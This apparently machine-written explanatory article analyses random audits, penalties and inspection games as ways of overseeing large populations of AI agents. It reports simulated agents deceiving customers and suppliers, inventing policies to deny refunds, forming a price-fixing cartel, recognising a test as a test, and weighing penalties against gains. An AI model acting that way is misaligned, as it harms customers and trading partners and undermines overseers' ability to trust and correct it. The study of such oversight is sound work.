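# Random audits and sanctions for populations of AI agents

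## What random audits are and why they are proposed for AI agents

A random audit is a check of a randomly chosen action or report to find out whether someone broke a rule. Tax offices and ticket inspectors have long used random audits because they cannot check every return or passenger, and they penalise the violations they find. The risk of a heavy penalty gives people a reason to follow the rule even when nobody is checking. Random audits have now been proposed for AI agents, which act in such numbers that nobody can check everything they do.

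Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals, the people it works for. The instructions can be very general. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote one that amounts to "go and make $1 million on a retail website, starting from $100,000". The agent has to work out the rest, including whom to buy from, what to write to them and when to pay.

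Each agent involves several parties. The provider is the company that trains it. The operator is the person or firm that deploys it, such as a shop owner who puts it in charge of purchasing. The platform is the service where agents meet and transact, such as an online marketplace. It is not settled which of them should be held responsible for a violation. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. One is to register every agent to an identified person or company who is legally accountable for what it does. The other is to treat agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court can seize. Both options require a system for identifying and registering agents, which does not exist yet.

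### Why nobody checks everything

The first difficulty in monitoring AI agents is record-keeping. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use soon becomes impractical, and several companies hold the records without sharing them.

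Something then has to read the records. Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, uses classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden) to catch policy violations as its models produce text. These once added 23% to the computing cost. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that looks risky. Reading every record by machine may therefore add little to the computing cost. Judging what the machine flags is harder. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of the staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A reviewer at the bank would also have to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as time.

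Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* that many of the efficiencies expected from autonomous agents begin to disappear if a human must stay involved in every decision. The agents are useful largely because they can act without waiting for approval.

Network engineers had the same problem earlier and turned to sampling. With protocols such as NetFlow, they might log one in every 1,000 packets of data. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend similar sampling for agents, with heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored more than one summarising meeting notes.

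Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, is more doubtful. He argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Sampling partly addresses the concern about scale, because the auditor chooses how many checks to run. It does not help with decisions the auditor cannot interpret, because an audit deters nobody if the auditor examines a violation and fails to recognise it.

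### Do agents break rules when it pays?

Random audits are worth paying for only if agents break rules without them. The best-known evidence that they do comes from a 2026 study by Soltes and Harper Jung, a doctoral student at Harvard, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on realistic business tasks. They put 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, in charge of a simulated vending machine business and asked them to maximise profit over one simulated year. Each agent began with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set retail prices and deal with complaints. In some runs an agent operated alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The instructions neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it.

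According to the Harvard Gazette, the agents refused refunds by passing off defects as normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which fell apart when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

Agents paid $2 a day to operate plus a fee for the text they processed, so considering a refund request cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they weighed requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them outright, often without review. The gain from breaking a rule therefore includes the effort saved by not complying. An auditor who ignores this saving will set the penalty too low.

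Soltes and Jung describe cases but give no rates. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from the same simulation, based on 2,583 emails that agents running 13 different models sent one another in 20 simulated years. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. By that measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and all 20 runs had some. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% concerned collusion.

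Soltes calls the misconduct in his study unambiguously deliberate, but intent is less clear in the agents' emails. Li and colleagues had reasoning records for 218 of the misaligned emails, and the records confirmed intent in only 33, mostly for collusion. The main analysis confirmed intent in none of 131 false claims. These counts are lower bounds, since the records are summaries of the models' reasoning, and another 69 emails looked innocent although the reasoning behind them showed knowing misrepresentation. Still, much of the misconduct looks like carelessness. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its own bank ledger, and in 73% of cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day.

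A penalty deters only deliberate choices, so it cannot deter an agent from misremembering a payment. A penalty on the agent's operator can still reduce such errors if it leads the operator to pay for an agent that checks its ledger properly.

Newer models behave differently but still misbehave. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy. Greater skill does not seem to help either. Li and colleagues found no correlation between how much money a model made on its own and how often it sent misaligned emails.

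All of this happened in a simulation, and the models may recognise it as one. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays a post in which Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending business as a test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Its behaviour there is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. But the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, showed that the concern also applies outside simulations.

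Experiments on delegation suggest that a clear prohibition would not have been enough to make the vending agents behave. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this but usually did not end it. Adding a penalty to the prohibition does not reliably solve the problem either. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of twelve models, found that naming the penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours violation. If agents do make that calculation, the penalty and the chance of being caught must be high enough together to make compliance the better choice.

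### The terms

An audit uses resources to check whether one action or report broke a rule. The audit rate, *p*, is the probability that a given action is audited. A sanction is the consequence of a violation found by an audit, such as a lower reward in training, a lost deposit, a suspension or a fine on the operator. The penalty, *F*, is everything the caught violator loses, including any gain it has to give back. The gain, *g*, is how much more the violator gets by breaking the rule than by complying.

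Audits can miss violations and can flag compliant actions. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that an audit of a violation finds it, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that an audit of a compliant action reports a violation. The vending emails give an idea of realistic values. Li and colleagues used a language model to read the emails and compared its verdicts on 50 emails with one author's labels. The model caught four of the seven emails that the author considered misaligned, which puts *d* at about 0.57, and wrongly flagged one of the other 43, which puts *f* at about 0.02. Seven misaligned emails is a very small sample, so the true values could be quite different.

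The remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is a party's total gains minus its total losses from an outcome. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random, with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can learn to beat a player who always opens with rock, so a good player chooses at random, picking each move a third of the time. Auditors randomise for the same reason, because if they checked only on Mondays, violators would wait for Tuesday. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is in equilibrium when both players choose at random and pick each move a third of the time.

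Applying these terms to software requires an assumption about what the agent is trying to maximise. Hadfield and Koh note that developers build AI agents to achieve objectives, which makes standard economic models a natural fit, but that training leaves the agents' actual goals opaque. An auditor can therefore know the exact fine and the operator's exact profit without knowing the agent's goals.

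### Three aims of an audit

Auditors may want to deter violations, estimate how common they are, or remove the violators. A single programme can serve all three aims, but each calls for different design choices.

Random audits deter violations only if whoever decides whether to commit one knows, or learns from experience, that audits happen and that the penalty is large. A programme that deters everyone finds no violations, so the number it finds is a bad measure of its success.

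An auditor can estimate how common violations are without penalizing anyone, provided that every action has a known chance of selection and the auditor knows roughly how often audits err. Li and colleagues' study of the emails measured a rate in this way and punished nobody. Targeted audits, which follow up suspicious signs instead of relying on chance alone, bias the estimate unless the auditor corrects for the targeting. In the vending simulation, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when the recipient had recently sent the sender a misaligned email. An auditor who looked only at such emails would find more violations per audit but would overstate how common they are in the whole market.

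That is not a drawback for removal, which aims to find particular violators and shut them out. Removal also works on agents that no penalty can influence, such as a badly built one that keeps making the same false claim. It depends on a reliable way to tell agents apart, and on a minority of agents committing most of the violations. The second condition looks doubtful in the vending data. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, which suggests that some agents are much worse than others. But 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one misaligned email. If a platform had audited enough to catch all 59 and expelled each after a single offence, it would have lost about three quarters of its participants.

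### A running example

To make audit schemes easier to compare, suppose that a platform hosts 10,000 agents and each takes one action a day that could break a rule. All amounts below are in the same unit of money.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day, one by each agent | | 10,000 |
| Gain from a violation | *g* | 10 |
| Cost of one audit | | 4 |
| Probability that an audit of a violation finds it | *d* | 0.8 |
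| Penalty for a caught violator | *F* | 200 |

We assume for now that audits raise no false alarms, that every agent knows the numbers in the table, and that each agent cares only about its own payoff. The table omits the audit rate *p* because the platform has to choose it.

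## How the audit rate and the penalty trade off

An agent that breaks a rule gains *g* and risks losing *F*. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treated breaking a rule as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits.

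### The deterrence condition

The calculation is short for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. An audit has to happen and also find the violation, so the violator loses *F* with probability *p* × *d*. Violating therefore has an average payoff of *g* − *p* × *d* × *F*, and complying has a payoff of zero. Compliance is at least as good when

*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

This is the deterrence condition. The lowest audit rate that satisfies it is *p* = *g* / (*d* × *F*).

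In the running example, the break-even audit rate is 10 / (0.8 × 200), or 6.25%, so the platform audits 625 of the 10,000 daily actions at a cost of 2,500. (An agent is indifferent at exactly this rate, so a real platform would audit slightly more.) If the platform can collect at most 50 from a violator, the rate rises to 25%, which means 2,500 audits costing 10,000 a day. With a penalty below 12.5, even auditing every action would deter nobody.

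Because all agents in the example have the same gain, deterrence is all or nothing, and everyone violates at 6% while nobody does at 6.25%. Real gains vary. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 20, the 6.25% rate would deter half the agents, and deterring the rest would take another 2,500 a day. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, argue that it is usually best to leave some violations undeterred. If the expected penalty equals the harm a violation causes, the agents who are only just deterred have gains about equal to that harm. Auditing a little less then saves money, and society loses almost nothing when those agents violate.

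That argument counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that anyone sees the gains from murder or arson as a benefit, and a platform's operator may not count profits from deceiving suppliers as one either. Stigler still accepted incomplete enforcement because complete enforcement costs too much.

The platform may not know *g*, since any effort saved is hard to see from outside. An older formula, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, doesn't require estimating *g*. It sets the penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of punishment. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives an example in which a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection lead to a fine of $4,000. Anyone whose gain is smaller than the harm then complies.

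This reasoning applies even to agents that don't do the arithmetic. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a language model in training, where an audit can lower the reward for a bad answer. They say that training gives a model an incentive for a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Their "deterrence margin" is the audit rate times the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit, minus the extra reward the model gets from misbehaving. With perfect audits the margin is *p* × *F* − *g*, and training pushes towards good behaviour when it is positive.

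### False alarms

Now suppose that audits sometimes accuse honest agents. An agent that complies loses *F* with probability *p* × *f*, so complying has an average payoff of −*p* × *f* × *F* instead of zero. The deterrence condition becomes

*p* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*.

Polinsky and Shavell, crediting Png, explain that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Missed violations lower the expected penalty for violating, and false alarms raise the expected penalty for complying, so both give an agent less reason to comply. If the detection rate *d* equals the false-alarm rate *f*, agents face the same expected penalty whether or not they comply, and no penalty deters violations, however large it is.

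With a false alarm rate of 0.05, the audit rate in the running example rises from 6.25% to about 6.7%, which adds 42 audits a day. Each day, about 33 honest agents lose 200 each to false alarms. Their losses total 6,667, while the audits themselves cost 2,667. The losses average 0.67 per action, so an agent whose honest business earns less than that per action would do better to leave the platform.

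Raising the penalty and auditing less often does not reduce this cost. Only a more accurate audit does. At the lowest audit rate that deters, an honest agent pays on average *g* × *f* / (*d* − *f*) per action, which does not depend on *p* or *F*. Suppose the platform audits every flagged action a second time and penalises only if both audits report a violation. If the two audits err independently, the detection probability falls to 0.64 and the false alarm rate to 0.0025. The platform then has to audit 7.8% of actions and spends about 3,290 a day, including the second checks, which is about 630 more than before. Wrongful penalties fall from 6,667 a day to about 390. If both audits use the same language model, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller.

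Agarwal and colleagues also consider errors in which a model fails to do what it intends. It may try to answer truthfully and state something false, or try to mislead and happen to be right. If this happens with probability ε in both directions, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. An agent that fails to carry out its intention one time in ten would raise the required audit rate from 6.7% to 8.3%. Careless agents are harder to deter even from deliberate violations, because trying to be honest protects them less.

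### When the violator chooses how much to hide

So far the agent has had only two options, but a taxpayer can also choose how much income to hide. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modeled that choice in 1972. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* compares it to choosing between a safe and a risky investment. Declared income is the safe asset, because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is the risky one, because the taxpayer saves tax at the rate *t* on every unit hidden if the tax office misses it, but pays a higher penalty rate, θ, on every unit if the office finds it.

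The taxpayer hides some income whenever *t* is greater than the probability of discovery times θ. This is the deterrence condition again, with *t* as the gain and θ as the penalty, both per unit of income. The taxpayer's attitude to risk affects how much they hide, but not whether they hide any.

Suppose someone earns 100, the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Evasion then stops when the probability of discovery reaches 50%, however much the taxpayer dislikes risk. At 40%, a taxpayer with moderate aversion to risk (logarithmic utility) hides about 47 of the 100, and at 45% about 23. A taxpayer with twice the relative risk aversion hides about 24 and 12. A platform that audits too rarely to stop violations may still reduce their size, provided that the violators dislike risk. An agent indifferent to risk would hide everything until the probability reached 50% and nothing afterwards.

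In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected Allingham and Sandmo's model by applying the penalty to the unpaid tax, as many tax laws do, instead of to the hidden income. In the original model, a higher tax rate makes hiding income more profitable, but it also makes the taxpayer poorer and so less willing to take risks. In Yitzhaki's version, the penalty rises with the tax, so only the second effect remains and higher taxes reduce evasion.

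In the numerical example, the tax rate rises from 30% to 40% while the probability of discovery stays at 40%. The moderately cautious taxpayer, who hid 47 at the lower tax rate, now hides everything if the penalty remains at 60% of hidden income, but hides 30 if the penalty is always twice the unpaid tax.

Piolatto and Rablen note that much of the evidence contradicts Yitzhaki's prediction, so the model is a poor guide to how people respond to tax rates. The correction is still useful in practice because a penalty set as a multiple of the gain grows with the gain, so the platform does not have to change its audit rate whenever cheating becomes more profitable.

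The model also seems to predict far too much evasion. Sandmo points out that realistic audit rates are well below 10%, and at those rates the formula implies that almost everyone would cheat. Part of the explanation is that employers report wages directly to the tax office, so hiding them is pointless. Taxpayers may also overestimate the risk of an audit, and some feel guilty about cheating or fear the disgrace of being caught. Sandmo models conscience as a loss of utility from evading, which makes people comply even when cheating would raise their expected income. Training may give AI agents a similar reluctance to deceive, but the vending agents' behaviour suggests that a platform should not count on it.

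### Huge penalties and rare audits

Audits cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so an enforcer can save money by auditing less and fining more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine rises from $4,000 to $10,000 and the chance of detection falls from 25% to 10%. The expected fine is still $1,000, so people who care only about averages behave as before, and enforcement becomes much cheaper. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral towards risk, the best policy brings the probability of detection arbitrarily close to zero and makes the penalty correspondingly enormous. Becker also suggested that this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching relatively few.

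For the platform, without false alarms, the trade-off looks like this:

| Penalty | Audit rate needed | Cost per day | Average time between audits of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 10,000 | 4 days |
| 200 | 6.25% | 2,500 | 16 days |
| 2,000 | 0.625% | 250 | 160 days |
| 20,000 | 0.0625% | 25 | 1,600 days |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the penalty. Raising it from 50 to 200 saves 7,500 a day, while raising it from 2,000 to 20,000 saves only 225. Most objections to heavy penalties become stronger as the penalty grows, so the small saving from the last increase does little to outweigh them.

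One limit on the penalty is what the violator can pay. A penalty of 20,000 deters an operator with 500 no more than a penalty of 500 does. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the principal when the agent cannot pay, since otherwise the two together escape part of the fine. For AI agents, that means charging the operator. Penalising the dangerous act instead of the harm can also keep the penalty within the violator's means. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. Deterring its use takes an expected sanction of $10 million if the owner pays only after a rupture, but $1 million if the owner pays for using the tank. A platform could similarly penalise agents for sending payment claims without checking the ledger, rather than waiting until a false claim costs someone money.

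How much a heavier penalty reduces the need for audits depends on the operator's attitude to risk. Suppose an operator has wealth of 400 and its satisfaction grows with the square root of its wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion. With a penalty of 200, an audit rate of 5.4% is enough to deter it. With a penalty of 400, the rate falls to 1.8%, so doubling the penalty saves about two thirds of the audits, compared with half for a risk-neutral operator. Risk-seeking operators are deterred more by frequent audits than by heavy penalties. Becker noted that judges widely believed certainty to matter more than severity, and concluded that, if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk. Field experiments on tax and regulation have since tested the judges' belief more directly.

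The drawback of a large penalty is the risk to operators. If audits never err and every agent complies, nobody pays the penalty and its size does no harm. But with a penalty of 20,000 and the earlier false alarm rate of 0.05, the platform would wrongly fine one honest agent about every three days. The average cost per honest action would still be 0.67, but it would come as ruinous losses to a few unlucky operators. Polinsky and Shavell argue that because those who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it, the wish to spare them this risk can justify a substantially lower fine. A firm that runs thousands of agents can absorb occasional wrongful penalties as a business cost, but a shop owner with one purchasing agent cannot.

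Self-reporting can spare agents that have already broken a rule the risk of a large penalty. In the running example, the expected penalty for a violation is 10. If the platform charges 9.9 to any agent that reports its own violation, the agent prefers that certain payment to a small chance of losing 200, and deterrence hardly changes. Polinsky and Shavell add that early notice may allow someone to limit the damage. Self-reporting does not help honest agents that are penalized because of false alarms.

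Very rare audits also make the odds hard to judge. A platform should not count on agents or operators to overestimate the odds, as taxpayers may. An operator with 1,000 agents would see about 62 audits a day at a rate of 6.25% and could estimate the rate within a week. But at the rate in the bottom row of the table, an operator with one agent would wait more than four years for its first audit and might reasonably conclude that there are none. An agent that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) held the expected fine fixed in AI training and found that frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones.

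Fairness also limits how large the penalty can be. If operators regard a penalty of 20,000 for a gain of 10 as outrageous, the platform may be unable to impose it and will then have to audit more.

### Flat, proportional and graduated penalties

If every offence carries the maximum penalty, offenders also have no reason to keep an offence small. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the smaller violation.

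Suppose that each agent on the platform can choose between a small violation with a gain of 10 and a large one with a gain of 40, and that an audit is equally likely to find either. The platform could charge a flat penalty of 200 for both, a proportional penalty of 20 times the gain, or a graduated penalty that rises faster than the gain. The table gives the violator's average profit under each penalty at the audit rate of 6.25% and at 5%, the rate if the platform cut its audit budget.

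| Penalty for small / large violation | Small, at 6.25% | Large, at 6.25% | Small, at 5% | Large, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 200 / 200 | 0 | +30 | +2 | +32 |
| Proportional: 200 / 800 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Graduated: 200 / 1,000 | 0 | −10 | +2 | 0 |

The flat penalty deters the small violation but leaves the large one very profitable. To deter both, the platform would have to audit 25% of actions, at a cost of 10,000 a day. The proportional penalty deters both at 6.25%, but with little margin for error. If the audit rate slips to 5%, both violations become profitable and the large one pays four times as much, so agents that start to cheat will choose the large one. Only the graduated penalty still steers agents towards the small violation. Stigler's rule for marginal deterrence requires the expected penalty to rise by at least as much as the gain at every step up to a larger violation.

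Graduated penalties have a weakness if agents can divide their violations. At the 5% audit rate, four small violations bring the same total gain of 40 as one large violation, but their average profit is 8 instead of zero. Software can easily split an invoice into four, so the platform would have to add up related actions before deciding how large a violation was.

A platform that can collect at most 200, rather than 800 or 1,000, needs the 25% audit rate to deter the large violation. At that rate, a penalty of 50 is enough to deter the small violation, because each audit checks for both. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about police patrols and tax audits, which uncover many kinds of offence at once. The audit rate has to be high enough to deter the worst offences, so the penalties for lesser ones can stay well below the maximum. Raising the penalty for small violations to 200 would quadruple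 what an honest agent loses whenever an audit wrongly reports one.

If the platform can audit only 20% of actions, it can no longer deter the large violation, which brings an average profit of 8 even with the full penalty of 200. It can still make the small violation more profitable than the large one by cutting the small violation's penalty to 10, which raises its average profit to 8.4. But every agent would then commit the small violation, including those that have no opportunity for a large one and would have been deterred by the old penalty. The platform should accept that only if large violations do much more harm than small ones.

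## What happens when the auditor cannot commit to auditing

So far the platform has picked an audit rate and kept to it. But once every agent complies, each audit costs 4 and finds no violations, so the platform has reason to stop. Agents that expect it to stop will go back to violating.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compared deciding whether to go out without an umbrella to deciding whether to speed in a car. The chance of rain does not depend on what the person decides, but police respond to how drivers behave. Tsebelis called treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The deterrence condition treats the audit rate like the chance of rain, which is right only if the auditor fixes the rate in advance and sticks to it.

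### The inspection game

Game theorists call the situation without such a promise an inspection game. One side decides whether to inspect, the other decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice first. In the running example, suppose that each violation does 50 in damage to the platform and that catching it lets the platform recover 40, for instance by reversing a payment. The average payoffs for one action are then as follows.

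| | Platform audits | Platform does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −150, platform −22 | agent +10, platform −50 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, platform −4 | agent 0, platform 0 |

In every cell of this table, one side gains by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each side picks an option and stays with it. If the agent violates, the platform does better to audit, and if the platform audits, the agent does better to comply. But if the agent complies, the platform saves 4 by not auditing, and if the platform does not audit, the agent gains 10 by violating.

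The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The agent will randomise only if violating and complying have the same expected payoff, which happens at the break-even audit rate of 6.25%. The platform will randomise only if the average audit recovers exactly its cost. If a share *v* of actions are violations, this requires *v* × 0.8 × 40 = 4, so *v* is 12.5%.

The platform then spends 2,500 a day on 625 audits and recovers the same amount from the roughly 62 violations it catches. About 1,190 other violations a day go unpunished. One action in eight breaks the rules, even though the platform audits at the rate that was supposed to deter every agent.

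Neither the platform nor the agents have to aim for these rates. When more than 12.5% of actions are violations, audits are worth more than they cost, so the platform runs more of them and agents no longer gain by violating. When fewer are, the platform cuts back on audits and violating becomes worthwhile again. If the two rates keep swinging, they do so around the equilibrium.

### Why a heavier penalty may change nothing

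Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs. The table shows what this does to the usual policy levers.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Penalty doubled to 400 | 3.125% | 12.5% |
| Gain from violating doubled to 20 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Value of a catch doubled to 80 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Cost of an audit halved to 2 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
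| Detection probability raised to 1 | 5% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty halves auditing and leaves violations unchanged, a paradox that Tsebelis pointed out. The heavier penalty deters agents at first, but the platform responds to the drop in violations by auditing less, until violating is as attractive as before. The platform saves no money, because it spends 1,250 less on audits and recovers 1,250 less from catches. Doubling what the auditor earns from a catch does halve violations, because auditing is then worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

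The paradox depends on who gets the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a version in which the inspector collects it, so a heavier fine increases the reward for inspecting and violations fall. If the platform received the whole penalty of 200 for each catch instead of 40, the violation rate would be 2.5%, and doubling the penalty would halve that rate. But if audits make mistakes, keeping the fines can also give the platform a reason to audit honest agents. With a false alarm rate of 0.05, auditing an honest agent would bring in 10 on average and cost 4. The platform would audit every action whether or not anyone was cheating, and honest agents would lose 100,000 a day.

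### What people do in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the paradox on 196 people. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 for exposing a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in 15 of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other 15, with the order varying between sessions. In equilibrium, people should steal half the time whatever the penalty, and the heavier penalty should cut inspections from 83% to 20%.

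The results come from Rauhut and Junker (2009), *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, first half of session | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, second half | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
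| 25, first half of session | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, second half | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors checked less often under the heavier penalty, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts, and theft fell by about 20 percentage points. People responded only partly to the financial incentives. With a penalty of 25, stealing lost money on average at the observed inspection rates, yet a third to a half of decisions were still thefts. With a penalty of 6, stealing was profitable, but roughly a third of decisions were honest.

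Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment. Simulated players who kept perfect track of their experience and always took the better option reproduced the theoretical averages. The simulation came closest to the real participants when random noise influenced each decision about as much as calculation did. They conclude that penalties deter people because people are poor strategists.

If so, a platform should be careful about relying on the result, because auditing software that tracks the violation rate and drops unprofitable audits could behave much more as the theory predicts than the Leipzig volunteers did. The inspectors may also have had too little time to adjust, since Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game and each penalty lasted 15 rounds. A platform's auditors would have years to do so.

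The theory also predicts that rewarding inspectors more will reduce theft without changing how often they inspect, and this held up somewhat better. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested it in a similar experiment with 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections rose. Agarwal and colleagues, whose solver and auditor models play a version of the same game, similarly read the laboratory evidence on penalties as showing that heavier punishment reduces inspection and affects offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

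Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations but, oddly, that bonuses encourage them. This is easiest to see if the inspecting authority pays the bonus itself whenever it finds someone complying, because inspections then become more expensive and the authority wants to do fewer. On the platform, a bonus of 2 for each compliant agent audited would raise the violation rate from 12.5% to about 17.6%. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

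### A model in which penalties work again

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who imitate others instead of calculating their best strategy. Each occasionally compares results with a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer if the peer did better. In an infinite population, crime and inspection would cycle around the equilibrium forever, and crime would average its equilibrium rate whatever the penalty, but in a finite population chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies.

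Crime usually died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

The result that a large penalty eliminates crime depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that citizens only copy strategies that someone is already using, so crime can never return once the last criminal has gone honest. This is a poor description of a platform where operators keep deploying new agents and trying new tricks. The second is that every chance of switching strategies is divided by the largest payoff difference in the game. A very large penalty therefore makes inspectors slow to change their behavior, and they keep inspecting while crime disappears. In effect, the penalty works because the inspectors do not react, which is close to assuming that they can commit to inspecting.

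The penalty also stops mattering when inspectors are very scarce, as they would be on a platform with thousands of agents. The outcome then depends on the initial crime rate. If that is below the equilibrium rate, inspecting isn't worthwhile, all the inspectors quit, and everyone ends up a criminal. A platform that launched with 5% violations would be in more danger than one that launched with 20%. It is hard to know how seriously to take this result, but a platform could plausibly disband its audit team after seeing few violations in its first year.

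### What commitment buys

In the 1960s, Michael Maschler studied an inspector who could announce a random inspection policy and be held to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the analysis and describes the policy as a roulette wheel that decides, with a probability anyone can verify, whether an inspection takes place. The inspector inspects at the same rate as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the inspected party now complies. When there are several periods, it complies for as long as the inspector has inspections left.

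The same rate can have such different effects because at 6.25% an agent is indifferent between complying and violating. Without commitment, the platform audits at that rate only if one action in eight is a violation, since otherwise the audits are not worth their cost. With commitment, the platform can audit even when the audits are not worth their cost, so it can set the rate slightly above 6.25%, where every agent strictly prefers to comply. The daily cost falls from 62,500, nearly all of it damage from violations, to the 2,500 spent on audits.

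This works only if the party making the promise prefers compliance to violations. The platform does, because each violation costs it 50. But a contractor who earns 40 for each violation it catches and bears none of the damage would rather see violations, because if every agent complied, the contractor would have costs and no income.

Agents also have to believe the promise. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows formally that when agents cannot observe the audit policy, they respond to the audit rate they believe in, and the true rate drops out of the deterrence condition. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that is unsure whether the inspector can inspect as often as it should. A period without an audit increases the firm's doubt, and the firm may then break the rules even though the inspector is working normally.

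This could happen quickly on the platform. Suppose an operator with one agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the platform audits 8% of actions and a 10% chance that it has secretly stopped. The operator expects an audit rate of 7.2%, which is enough to deter it. After 12 days without an audit, the operator puts the chance that the platform has stopped at about 23% and expects an audit rate of 6.1%, which is too low to deter it. More than a third of such operators would go 12 days without an audit even if the platform were still auditing 8% of actions.

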